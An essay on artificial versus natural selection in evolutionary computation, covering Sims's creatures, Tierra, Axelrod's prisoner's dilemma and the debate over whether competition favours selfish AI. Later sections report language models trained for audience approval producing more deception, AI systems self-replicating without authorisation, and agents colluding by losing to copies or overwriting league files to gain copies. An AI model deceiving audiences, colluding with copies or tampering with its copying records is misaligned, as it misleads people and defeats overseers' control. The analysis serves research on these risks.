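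Tim Taylor, who works on artificial life, gives the difference less weight in *Creativity in Evolution*. He groups Sims's creatures with Hillis's sorting networks and points out that both still compete in a game defined from outside. They can find new ways to play it but can't develop a new game. Ray and Taylor agree on how the experiment worked, but Ray emphasises what determines success in the contest, while Taylor emphasises who chose the contest.

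### Can artificial selection produce what nobody specified?

Channon and Damper argue that artificial selection can select only for what someone has specified, so anything else that emerges during evolution must come from another aspect of selection, which arises from the system's own dynamics. They call this natural selection. Adami (1995) similarly argues that if fitness is judged from outside a system, the system can never learn anything beyond the boundaries that the fitness function sets.

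Channon and Damper's main example is a 1987 experiment by Sannier and Goodman. Simulated individuals moved around a world with two farms, whose summers came at different times. They gained strength by eating, reproduced when their strength rose above one threshold and died when it fell below another. A farm produced less food after individuals had eaten too much or too little there.

Some individuals evolved into farmers, who stayed on one farm, and others into nomads, who travelled between the two farms and arrived at each in its summer. When the researchers separated the groups, the farmers survived without the nomads, but the nomads couldn't survive without the farmers, because the farms deteriorated while the nomads were away. The rules for eating, reproduction and death were the same in both tests, so the nomads' success depended on which other individuals were present.

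The example is convincing, but the general argument depends on what "specified" means. Sims selected swimming creatures for speed, and some evolved snake-like bodies. If a trait counts as specified only when it appears in the fitness function, nobody specified the snake-like body. Yet selection for speed is enough to explain it, with no need for a natural component.

The philosopher Elliott Sober makes a similar point with a child's toy that lets only the smallest balls fall through its holes. If all the smallest balls are green, green balls end up at the bottom, although the toy sorts only by size.

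A broader definition would count every consequence of the designer's rules as specified. That would cover the snake-like body, but also the nomads, whose success followed from the rules too. Channon and Damper's argument therefore needs a definition between these two. A trait could count as specified if the designer's rules determine whether selection favours it, whatever other evolving agents are present. The snake-like body would then count as specified, because it is fast regardless of the other agents, but the nomads' travelling would not.

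### Explicit and implicit fitness

Miconi raises a related problem with the idea of evolution without a fitness function. Every simulation needs rules for when individuals die and reproduce, and these rules are a kind of fitness function, which Miconi calls the explicit fitness function. The implicit fitness function is the set of traits that turn out to help individuals meet the conditions in those rules.

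Suppose an individual may reproduce whenever it reaches a certain level of energy. If it can gain energy only by covering ground, selection favours speed, which is a fixed target even though the programmer never specified it. If individuals can also take energy from one another, the best way to gain it may depend on how the others behave. The explicit rule is the same in both cases, but only the second has an implicit fitness function that changes as the population evolves.

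Miconi sorts evolving systems into four levels:

| Level | Implicit fitness function |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fixed in advance, with no significant effect from coevolution |
| 1 | Affected by coevolution, but settles into a single stable function |
| 2 | Several functions arise in response to one another, but only a limited number |
| 3 | New functions keep arising in response to one another |

A population that cycles endlessly through the same strategies is at level 2. In some variants of levels 1 and 2, the outcome is unpredictable and can differ between runs.

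Miconi suggests telling level 0 from level 1 by letting only one individual evolve while the rest of the population stays fixed. If evolution produces the same results, coevolution made no difference. Zaman and colleagues ran a similar test, in which a whole population of hosts evolved with frozen parasites, and coevolution did make a difference.

Miconi's test detects changes in the strength of selection as well as its direction. Suppose an agent evolves against opponents fixed at 20 in the number game where the larger number wins. Once it reaches 21, it always wins, so selection no longer favors larger numbers. If the opponents evolve too, the numbers can keep rising. The results differ even though a larger number never does worse than a smaller one against any opponent.

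### The argument for "partly natural"

Ray states his verdict in a few sentences. The argument behind it can take this form:

1. The designer specifies the payoff rule, while evolution determines the mix of opponents.
2. Under the same payoff rule, different mixes can favour different agents.
3. The payoff rule alone therefore doesn't determine which agents selection favours.
4. The rest depends on interactions within the evolving system, not on a standard that someone imposes on it.
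5. Selection that depends on such interactions is natural to that extent.
6. Selection by coevolving opponents is therefore partly natural.

The first premise needs some qualification, because designers also choose the starting population, the mutations and, in a league, the agents' roles, all of which affect the mix. The second premise holds for hawks and doves and for rock-paper-scissors, but not for a contest decided by strength alone. So the argument can't show that all competitive coevolution is partly natural.

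#### Does the payoff rule already determine everything?

One objection is that the population adds nothing to the specification. The payoff table gives the result of every possible meeting, including those between agents that haven't evolved yet. The designer also writes the algorithm that turns payoffs into offspring. Whatever happens later follows from these choices, so the design already implies how fitness depends on the population.

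In one sense, the programmer does specify what evolves in Sims's contest, because a program that starts with the same random seed produces the same run every time. But this is true of everything that evolves on a computer, even in a world with no goal or score. The objection therefore doesn't give a reason to distinguish Sims's contest from the systems that Ray marks as completely natural.

An agent's fitness is its average payoff, Σ_j p_j A_ij, where A_ij is agent i's payoff against opponent j and p_j is that opponent's share of the population. The payoff rule determines only the values of A, so two runs with the same payoff table can favour different agents at the same generation if their population shares differ. A designer who wants to know which agent selection favours has to look at the population as well as the rule.

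The objection still has some merit where the payoff table determines the final outcome. If hawks and doves reproduce in proportion to fitness, the population's current makeup affects only the path to the balance point. The makeup matters more in other games. The starting mix can decide the winner when each type does best against its own kind, and in rock-paper-scissors the favoured type keeps changing.

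#### Is an unexpected result unspecified?

Evolution with a fixed fitness function often surprises its designers. Ray notes that some of Sims's creatures did their set tasks with completely unfamiliar movements, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects anecdotes of surprising results from the field. Surprise is therefore not evidence of natural selection, since many ordinary optimisation runs also produce it.

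Channon and Damper accept that artificial selection can produce solutions nobody anticipated. For example, a solution might exploit a property of the simulated body that the experimenter didn't know about. They don't count this as evolutionary emergence, because the surprise comes from the observer's lack of knowledge.

This is a good reply, since surprising results can follow from a fixed rule. Results that depend on the population can also be predictable. For example, a designer can predict exactly when hawks will do better than doves, even though this depends on the share of hawks. The argument for "partly natural" therefore shouldn't rely on surprise.

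### A test for population control

A more direct test is to keep the payoff rule constant, change the population, and see whether selection switches from favouring one agent to favouring another. If it does, the population affects the direction of selection. Selection whose strength or direction depends on the evolving population is called endogenous selection.

The opponents should come from populations that evolution actually produced. If one agent does better against some possible opponents and its rival does better against others, a designer can always construct two mixes of opponents that reverse the agents' ranking. This shows that a reversal is possible, but not that it affects a run. If the contests involve chance, the researcher also has to repeat them, because noise can reverse the ranking even when the agents' true fitness hasn't changed.

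#### Fitness sharing

Fitness sharing is a problem for this test. In the earlier example with niches worth 10 and 5, crowding in the richer niche can make selection favour individuals in the poorer one. But the designer deliberately made fitness depend on crowding and can calculate where the population will settle.

One solution is to run the test on scores before sharing. An individual in the richer niche then scores 10 and one in the other niche scores 5, whatever the mix, so the reversal comes from the formula that converts raw scores into fitness. Between hawks and doves, however, the raw average payoffs reverse.

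This solution works only if the raw score doesn't depend on the population. In *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking*, Lorantos and Spector (2025) evolve patterns in Lenia, a simulated world of continuously changing cells. They compare individuals by how distinctive they are, how sparsely populated their region of the search space is, and how well they regulate themselves. An individual's distinctiveness depends on the others, but Lorantos and Spector chose to reward it. They call these objectives "intrinsic", although Packard's definition doesn't clearly cover goals chosen in advance.

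The test therefore shows whether selection depends on the population, but not whether the designer intended it to, since a designer can create endogenous selection on purpose.

#### Sorting networks

Flawed sorting networks pass the test. In the earlier example, the favoured network switches between X and Y as the mix of parasites changes, although the outcome of each test stays the same.

The parasites present can determine which flawed network spreads, but they can never make a flawed network rank above a perfect one. They therefore influence the path of evolution without changing what the designer counts as a solution.

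#### Sims's creatures

The scoring formula is not the source of any reversals in Sims's contest. It is equivalent to

f₁ = 2d₂ / (d₁ + d₂)

Suppose each creature finished at its own fixed distance, whoever it faced. Against an opponent at distance 2, a creature at distance 1 would score 1.33 and one at distance 2 would score 1. Against an opponent at distance 6, they would score 1.71 and 1.5. The closer creature would score higher in both cases, as it would against an opponent at any other distance above zero.

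A reversal is possible because the creatures can block an opponent or move the cube, so the distances depend on who is competing. One large creature could walk away with the cube and beat some opponents by a wide margin, but it was slow to reach the cube and tended to lose to faster opponents. Suppose it scored 1.8 against a slow champion and 0.6 against a fast one, while another creature scored 1.2 against both. Changing the champion would then reverse which of the two creatures selection favoured.

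Sims's results make such reversals plausible but don't prove them. In some runs, the lead passed back and forth between the two species many times. An arms race in strength alone could produce the same pattern, with each species improving in turn. A proper test would compare how two creatures from the same species score against champions from different generations.

#### AlphaStar's league

A league has many rock-paper-scissors cycles, and in each one a change of opponents can reverse which of two strategies does better. In AlphaStar's league, nearly all of these cycles included exploiters, so changing which exploiters an agent meets could change which strategies do best. Changing the mix of main agents should matter less.

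But the designers put the exploiters there deliberately. Passing the test also doesn't make a league a case of natural selection, because agents that improve by learning may not reproduce at all.

### What counts as natural selection in biology?

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin gave a widely used statement of the conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals must vary (variation), their differences must affect how many offspring they leave (differential reproduction), and offspring must resemble their parents in those respects (heredity).

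These conditions don't depend on who or what causes the differences in reproduction. Dog breeding and an evolutionary algorithm with a fixed fitness function both meet them. Hillis's networks met them with and without parasites. In Lewontin's broad sense, then, selection by coevolving opponents and selection of sorting programs on a fixed list of tests can both be fully natural.

To detect natural selection, Miconi measured fitness transmission, the correlation between the reproductive success of parents and that of their children. If heritable traits affect reproduction, successful parents should tend to have successful children. He measured success by the number of grandchildren and corrected for the overlap that arises because a child's own offspring are also its parent's grandchildren.

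Miconi tested the measure on ordinary genetic algorithms with 1,000 individuals and 100 generations. One task was to get as many 1s as possible in a string of 20 digits. Fitness transmission stayed positive even after the population had found the best string, because mutation kept producing worse strings and selection kept removing them. When Miconi gave each newborn random genes instead of its parents' genes, the correlation disappeared.

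The measure shows whether inherited differences affect reproduction, but not whether a designer or the population sets the criterion for selection. It therefore detects what Miconi calls a signature of natural selection even when a programmer has completely fixed the goal.

Lewontin's conditions for natural selection distinguish two kinds of league. In the Capture the Flag population, losing agents copied better ones with small changes, which gave the population variation, heredity and differential copying. AlphaStar's learning agents didn't copy one another, so they could face changing opponents without any selection among themselves.

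#### Darwin's unconscious selection

In *The Origin of Species*, Darwin described unconscious selection, which falls between deliberate breeding and natural selection. It happens when people breed from their best animals without aiming for a particular form. For example, someone who wants good pointers breeds from the best dogs they own, with no wish to change the breed permanently, but over many generations the breed changes anyway.

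The designer of a contest is in some ways like the owner of the pointers. Sims kept the creatures that did well and let their form change. He didn't decide in advance whether the winner should have legs or a single long arm. Likewise, a chess programmer can reward wins without knowing which style of play will produce them.

But keeping the best animals doesn't by itself make selection depend on the population. Darwin thought a similar process had made English racehorses faster and larger than their Arab ancestors. If one horse is consistently faster than another, adding other horses to the race doesn't change which of the two is faster. Fighting cocks may be different, because a style that defeats one opponent can fail against another. If every owner breeds from winners, the style one owner's birds need depends partly on what the other owners have bred.

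*The Beginning and the End* (2013) quotes the philosopher Michael Ruse, who likens sexual selection through male combat to a fight between two cocks. In the wild, the rivals help determine which males reproduce, and no owner decides that winners should breed. In a breeding programme based on cockfights, the owner makes that decision, but the rivals still affect which birds win.

The comparison with unconscious selection is limited because a designer of competitive coevolution usually has a deliberate goal, even without knowing what form a successful agent will take. Darwin's dog owners didn't intend to change the breed, but Hillis added parasites because he wanted better sorting networks.

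### Tierra and other worlds without a score

Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer that runs programs written in its own machine language. It has no contest for a designer to score. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) started it with one handwritten program of 80 instructions. The program found its own beginning and end, asked for free memory, copied itself there one instruction at a time, and started the copy as a new program. Random errors introduced variation. As memory filled up, programs competed for space and processing time.

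Ray considered self-copying essential. If a simulator copies the individuals, the programmer must also decide in advance how it selects them. In *Tierra*, Ray says the only clearly defined fitness criterion is the one found in nature, the ability to replicate.

Ray's programs evolved ecological relationships that he hadn't programmed as goals. Some programs lost almost half their code, including the part that did the copying. These parasites reproduced by running a neighbouring program's copying code, and could reproduce almost twice as fast as their hosts. Resistant hosts then evolved, followed by hosts that made parasites copy the host's code instead of their own.

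The parasites depended on the population. A parasite could reproduce faster than the hosts near it, but without hosts it couldn't reproduce at all. The rules for memory and processing time were the same in both situations.

Other improvements depended much less on neighbours. Some programs evolved to about a quarter of the length of Ray's original and could still copy themselves. A shorter program has less to copy, which is an advantage among many kinds of neighbours. Natural selection can therefore favour a trait for much the same reason in many populations, as it does when animals adapt to a cold climate.

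Whether a designer scores the agents and whether the population can reverse the direction of selection are therefore separate questions:

| | Population doesn't reverse who is favoured | Population can reverse who is favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Designer scores the agents | Sorting programs on fixed lists | Flawed sorting networks with evolving parasites |
| No designer's score | Shorter self-copying programs across many mixes | Parasites and hosts in Tierra |

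This weakens the fifth premise of the argument for "partly natural". An evolving rival can help determine which agents reproduce, as it does in nature, but the designer still decides what counts as success. Ray's verdict is reasonable if "partial" means that selection shares this feature with nature, but misleading if it suggests that the designer's goal has partly disappeared. The term "endogenous selection" is more precise because it describes the population's influence without implying that the goal is natural.

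#### The programmer's remaining influence

Even Tierra involves some artificial selection. When memory filled up, the system deleted programs, mostly the oldest, and it deleted programs sooner if they caused certain errors. Channon and Damper count this as a degree of artificial selection, but they still treat Tierra as a natural selection system.

Ray's programming language also made some relationships between programs easy to evolve. Programs found code by searching for short patterns, and they could run a neighbour's code. Channon and Damper show that changing a single bit in one pattern can turn the original program into a parasite, and that changing another bit can produce a host that resists such parasites. These relationships are therefore less remarkable than they first appear, though Channon and Damper still regard Tierra as an important achievement.

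Taylor (2014) adds in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* that Tierra's programs didn't copy everything they needed. The system automatically gave each new copy a simulated processor with its own small working memory. Removing the designer's score also didn't lead to endless innovation, since runs eventually produced only changes with no effect on fitness.

Channon and Damper went further in Geb, a world of 20 by 20 squares in which simulated organisms move, fight and reproduce. No global rule deletes organisms, as they explain in *The Evolutionary Emergence of Socially Intelligent Agents*. The first species to dominate turned in circles while trying to fight and reproduce. This created the conditions in which a new behaviour was useful, and other organisms evolved to turn towards members of the dominant species and hold their direction while trying to kill them and reproduce.

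Miconi's Evosphere comes closer to a designed contest. Block creatures live on the surface of a small simulated planet and damage one another through physical contact. If a creature dies from damage, the simulator replaces it with a mutated copy of the creature that struck the fatal blow. If no creature was hitting it when it died, the replacement comes from randomly chosen parents. No one ranks the creatures, but the programmer's replacement rule still gives a creature one offspring for each kill.

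| System | What determines success | What makes the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting programs on fixed lists | The designer's tests | The algorithm |
| Sims's creatures | The designer's score in a contest with an evolving rival | The algorithm |
| Evosphere | Killing others, and chance after other deaths | The simulator |
| Tierra | Surviving and copying quickly | The programs, with new processors from the system |

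A designer who gives up control over the goal may not get a solution to a chosen problem. Tierra's programs evolved to copy themselves, so a designer who wanted a sorting network would have no reason to expect one. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* notes that systems without an explicit fitness function are usually used to study evolution rather than solve engineering problems. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015) asks how designers can add a fitness function for a particular problem and still keep evolution going. Competitive coevolution is one way to try, because the designer can fix the task while the opponents keep changing what it takes to succeed.

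## Does relative scoring favour traits the designer did not want?

When fitness depends on evolving opponents, selection may favour traits the designer did not want. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran an early experiment of this kind with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other gets nothing. In any one round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. When the same players meet many times, cooperating can earn a player more overall, because each can respond to the other's earlier moves.

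### Cooperation against fixed and evolving opponents

In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1987) wrote each strategy as a string of 70 letters, each C or D. Sixty-four of the letters gave the move for each possible history of the last three rounds, and the other six supplied an imaginary history for the start of the game.

He first evolved populations of 20 strategies against eight fixed opponents from a computer tournament with 62 entries. A strategy's scores against these eight predicted almost exactly how it would do against all 62. The tournament's winner was TIT FOR TAT, which cooperates on the first move and then repeats its opponent's last move. In most of the 40 runs, the population evolved strategies much like TIT FOR TAT, and these cooperated almost completely with seven of the eight opponents.

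In 11 runs, the typical strategy scored substantially more than TIT FOR TAT. It defected on the first move, and sometimes on the second, to find out what kind of opponent it faced. It then exploited one of the eight and returned to cooperation with most of the others. Axelrod doubted that these strategies would do as well in other environments. If each opponent's success determined how common it was, the exploited one would become rare, and exploiting it would no longer be an advantage.

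In ten further runs, each strategy played the other 19 members of its own population. Cooperation and average scores fell at first. After about 10 to 20 generations, strategies that returned cooperation began to spread, and cooperation and scores recovered.

The initial fall happened because, against an opponent that cooperates half the time whatever happens, defecting earns an average of 3 points a move and cooperating earns 1.5. The recovery needed several players who return cooperation. Suppose each of 20 strategies either always defects or plays TIT FOR TAT, in matches of 151 moves, the length Axelrod used. Two TIT FOR TAT players earn 453 points each, two defectors earn 151 each, and in a mixed match the defector earns 155 and TIT FOR TAT earns 150.

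| TIT FOR TAT players among the 20 | Average score of TIT FOR TAT | Average score of defectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150.0 | 151.2 |
| 2 | 165.9 | 151.4 |

A lone TIT FOR TAT player among defectors scores slightly worse than they do, but two TIT FOR TAT players score clearly better. The same payoff rule therefore favoured defection at one stage of Axelrod's runs and reciprocity at another.

The recovery also depended on counting points, which let both players in a match do well. TIT FOR TAT never outscores its opponent, because it defects only after the opponent has. If matches won had counted instead, TIT FOR TAT would have lost to every defector, 150 to 155, and drawn with copies of itself. A designer who counts wins instead of points can therefore punish cooperation that points would have rewarded.

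### When harming others pays

When fitness counts wins, lowering an opponent's score helps an agent as much as raising its own. In a small population, selection can favour harming others even when fitness is an ordinary total of points. An agent gets ahead if it lowers the others' fitness more than its own, a behaviour biologists call spite.

Maynard Smith called a strategy evolutionarily stable if selection keeps out rare alternatives once nearly everyone uses it. His definition assumed an infinite population. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended the idea to finite populations, where one individual can noticeably change the average.

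Suppose an act costs its doer c and costs one other member of the population, picked at random, h. In a population of N, the other N − 1 members lose an average of h/(N − 1) each. The act pays in relative terms if they lose more than the doer does:

h/(N − 1) > c, or h > c(N − 1)

Among five equally fit agents, one that gives up 1 unit of fitness to harm another increases its share of total fitness only if the harm exceeds 4. Suppose each agent has a fitness of 10 and one gives up 1 to destroy 6 of another's. The doer then has 9, the victim has 4 and the three bystanders have 10 each. If agents reproduce in proportion to fitness, the doer's expected share of the next generation rises from 20% to 9/43, or 20.9%. In a population of 100, the same act would lower the doer's share from 1% to about 0.91%.

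Bystanders gain more than the attacker, because they benefit from the victim's loss without losing anything themselves. Spite can still spread because an agent never attacks itself, so a spiteful agent can be attacked by one fewer agent than a peaceful one can. Its advantage is h/(N − 1) − c, however many others are spiteful. Once all five agents attack, each loses 1 by attacking and an average of 6 from the others' attacks, which leaves 3 of the original 10. As in the hawk–dove game, selection lowers the population's mean fitness.

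The selection method matters here too. After the first attack, the doer ranks fourth out of five, behind the bystanders. An algorithm that keeps only the best two or three would therefore remove it, but selection in proportion to fitness favours it.

N is the number of agents that compete for the same places in the next generation, which can be much smaller than the whole population. On Williams's grid, each host competed with its eight neighbours to reproduce. If a host could harm one of those neighbours, N would be about nine and the harm would have to exceed eight times the host's own loss. Harming a parasite wouldn't help a host overtake other hosts unless the payoff rule rewarded the harm.

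In a two-player match that only one player can win, N is effectively 2, so a player gets closer to winning whenever it sets its opponent back more than itself.

### Winning by unintended means

Making an opponent crash is the object of Core War. Most games have a different object, but a crash may still count as a win. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a student tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, opened with a move extremely far away. Opposing programs tried to enlarge their stored copy of the board to include that square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the game.

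The opponents were other students' programs, and they didn't evolve in response, so unintended ways of scoring well don't require coevolution, or even a contest. In another case from the collection, an evolutionary system had to repair a faulty sorting program. Its tests checked only whether the output was out of order, so it produced a program that always returned an empty list.

Coevolution can make such tricks less useful. If the tic-tac-toe opponents had evolved, programs that could handle a distant move would have had an advantage, and the trick would probably have stopped working. Similarly, the hiders in hide-and-seek learned to prevent box riding. Axelrod made the same point in his remark about the exploited opponent, since fixed opponents can reward an exploit indefinitely.

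Evolving opponents can eliminate a trick only if they have a way to counter it. If a program could stop the tournament's clock after taking the lead, no move by its opponent would help. The designer would have to fix the clock or change the rules.

### Deception in models trained to win audiences

In some contests, an audience picks the winner. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen and Llama to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. For every product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by another language model, chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write messages like the one the majority preferred. With an addition called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of the messages.

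Another language model then checked the messages for misleading or harmful content. The table shows the share it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

| Behaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting products | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist election messages | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
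| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone. The exception was Llama's disinformation rate on social media, which fell while the model became more popular with the audience.

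El and Zou's headline figures are a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. These figures make the effects seem larger than they were. The gains are percentage points above an even split with the untrained model, so a 7.5% rise means the audience chose the trained model's posts 57.5% of the time. The increases in disinformation are relative to low starting rates. For example, the 188.6% increase is the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in the table.

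Two of the three pairs also combine results from different training runs. When Llama was trained without text feedback, it gained 6.3 points in sales, but its deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%, not the 14.0% given in the pair. Llama also had the 4.9-point gain in votes, which is paired with Qwen's 22.3% increase in disinformation.

The persuasive effect seems to carry over to people. Human judges preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. But the results don't show that the false claims persuaded anyone. Those claims may have come with livelier writing that the audience liked, much as genes with little effect can spread alongside useful ones in Axelrod's simulations.

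The experiment also had no evolving opponents. The two messages in each pair came from the same model, and the simulated audience didn't change. The experiment therefore shows an effect of competing for approval, not of coevolution. To test coevolution, researchers could train two rival sellers against each other for many rounds and compare them with one trained against a frozen rival.

### Does competition favour selfish AI?

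Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, makes a much broader claim. He argues that competition among companies and armed forces will tend to favour AIs that deceive people, seek power and preserve themselves. His argument has three main steps:

1. AI systems vary, new ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others, so Lewontin's conditions for natural selection hold.
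2. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, which Hendrycks defines as behaviour that increases an agent's own propagation, often at others' expense. The agent doesn't have to intend this.
3. Competition pushes developers to give AIs more freedom and less supervision, so human intentions have less influence on which AIs spread.

For example, one company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The rival's AI has more options and may earn more, so other companies copy it.

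In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept the first step but argue that little follows from it about which traits will spread. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient, because people kept aggressive dogs from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and argue that this is still true of AI. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild.

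Domesticated AIs can still be unsafe, because people can breed for dangerous traits. An army might select the AIs that are best at killing. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that selection could favour selfish AIs if AIs copied themselves without human supervision and competed for resources such as money and computing time.

#### The debate in 2026

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on what they call evolvable AI. In the abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want central human control over the reproduction of AI systems to be "absolute and complete".

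They also consider the comparison with domestication too reassuring. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers several of their objections.

No single breeder controls which AI models spread, because anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and many users and competitors influence which versions spread. Boudry replies that dogs and crops also had thousands of independent breeders, and that breeders with different aims are unlikely to produce one selfish type. This reply holds only if their aims really differ. Sellers, candidates and influencers want different things, but they all want to persuade an audience, and in El and Zou's experiment, training models for each of these roles usually increased misleading or harmful content.

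Müller and colleagues also point out that selection continues after a company releases a model. The company may select for obedience, while a platform that uses the model selects for engagement. Boudry agrees that this can do harm but attributes the harm to people's choices, not to blind evolution. That is a fair defence of the word "domesticated", but the original designer still ends up with a trait they didn't want.

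Another objection is that breeders of AI select for intelligence, which may weaken their control. Boudry points to chess programs, which now play far better than any human but are no harder to control. This is good evidence that skill alone doesn't produce a drive for power. But a chess program can only choose moves, while an AI agent that writes code and uses the internet can affect much more, perhaps including what happens to itself.

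Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders can judge complex AIs only by their behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if a system fails in one case out of 10,000, a thousand random tests will miss the failure about 90% of the time. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged animals without understanding their genes. Dog breeding shows that selection on behaviour can work, but its failures are rarely catastrophic.

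Boudry also argues that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving people, because its future copies don't depend on whether it succeeds. This is true of a model that no longer learns and whose results nobody uses. It is less true when developers train on an audience's choices, as El and Zou did, because a false claim that wins over the audience then becomes more likely in the next version. Even so, this training rewards persuasive messages, not attempts by the model to preserve itself.

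The two sides disagree most about how close an ecosystem scenario is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they did so without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in computers. They argue that this ability could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin, though they don't attribute the ability itself to evolution. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but say that regulators need measurable thresholds to apply it.

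### Winning contests and securing copies

Part of the dispute comes from treating two kinds of success as one. An agent can get copies by winning contests, or it can get them in ways that bypass the contest. The total number of copies that agent i gets is

copies = g(f_i) + k_i

Here f_i is the agent's fitness, g is the designer's procedure for turning fitness into copies, and k_i is the number of copies the agent gets in any other way. If the designers of a league fully control copying, k_i is zero for every agent, so selection can favour a trait only through its effect on fitness.

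| Trait | Can selection favour it when designers control copying? |
|---|---|
| Playing better | Yes |
| Crashing or misleading opponents | Yes, if the payoff rule counts the result as a win |
| Harming rivals at a cost to oneself | Yes, if the harm is large enough for the number of rivals |
| Misleading a judge | Yes, if the judge's decision affects the payoff |
| Resisting deletion | No, unless it also helps the agent win |
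| Copying itself to another computer | No, unless it also helps the agent win |

AlphaStar's agents could act only by making moves in StarCraft II. A tendency to resist deletion couldn't have changed which agents the system froze or reset, so the league couldn't have selected for or against it. In the Capture the Flag population, where losing agents copied a winner's whole network, such a tendency could have spread by accident if a strong player had it.

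Agents can also help their own type without access to the copying procedure. Suppose two copies of an agent recognise each other by an unusual opening, and one deliberately loses. In a zero-sum game, their combined score stays the same, so selection in proportion to score would give the type no advantage. But if the league copies only its top scorer, the extra win improves the type's chances of being copied. In the prisoner's dilemma, copies that cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else could raise their combined score. A designer can make this harder by preventing agents from recognising their opponents.

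Hendrycks's definition of selfishness covers even a chess program that wins through good play, because every winner in a league with a fixed number of places increases its own propagation at others' expense. Evidence that competition favours selfish agents in this sense is therefore not evidence that it favours self-preservation or a drive for power.

Those traits become more of a concern if agents can influence copying directly. For example, an agent with access to the league's files might overwrite stored opponents with its own code. It would then gain copies without winning a match, and any copies that inherited the behaviour could do the same. Designers can check for this by comparing each agent's number of copies with the number its recorded scores predict, provided the agents can't alter those records.
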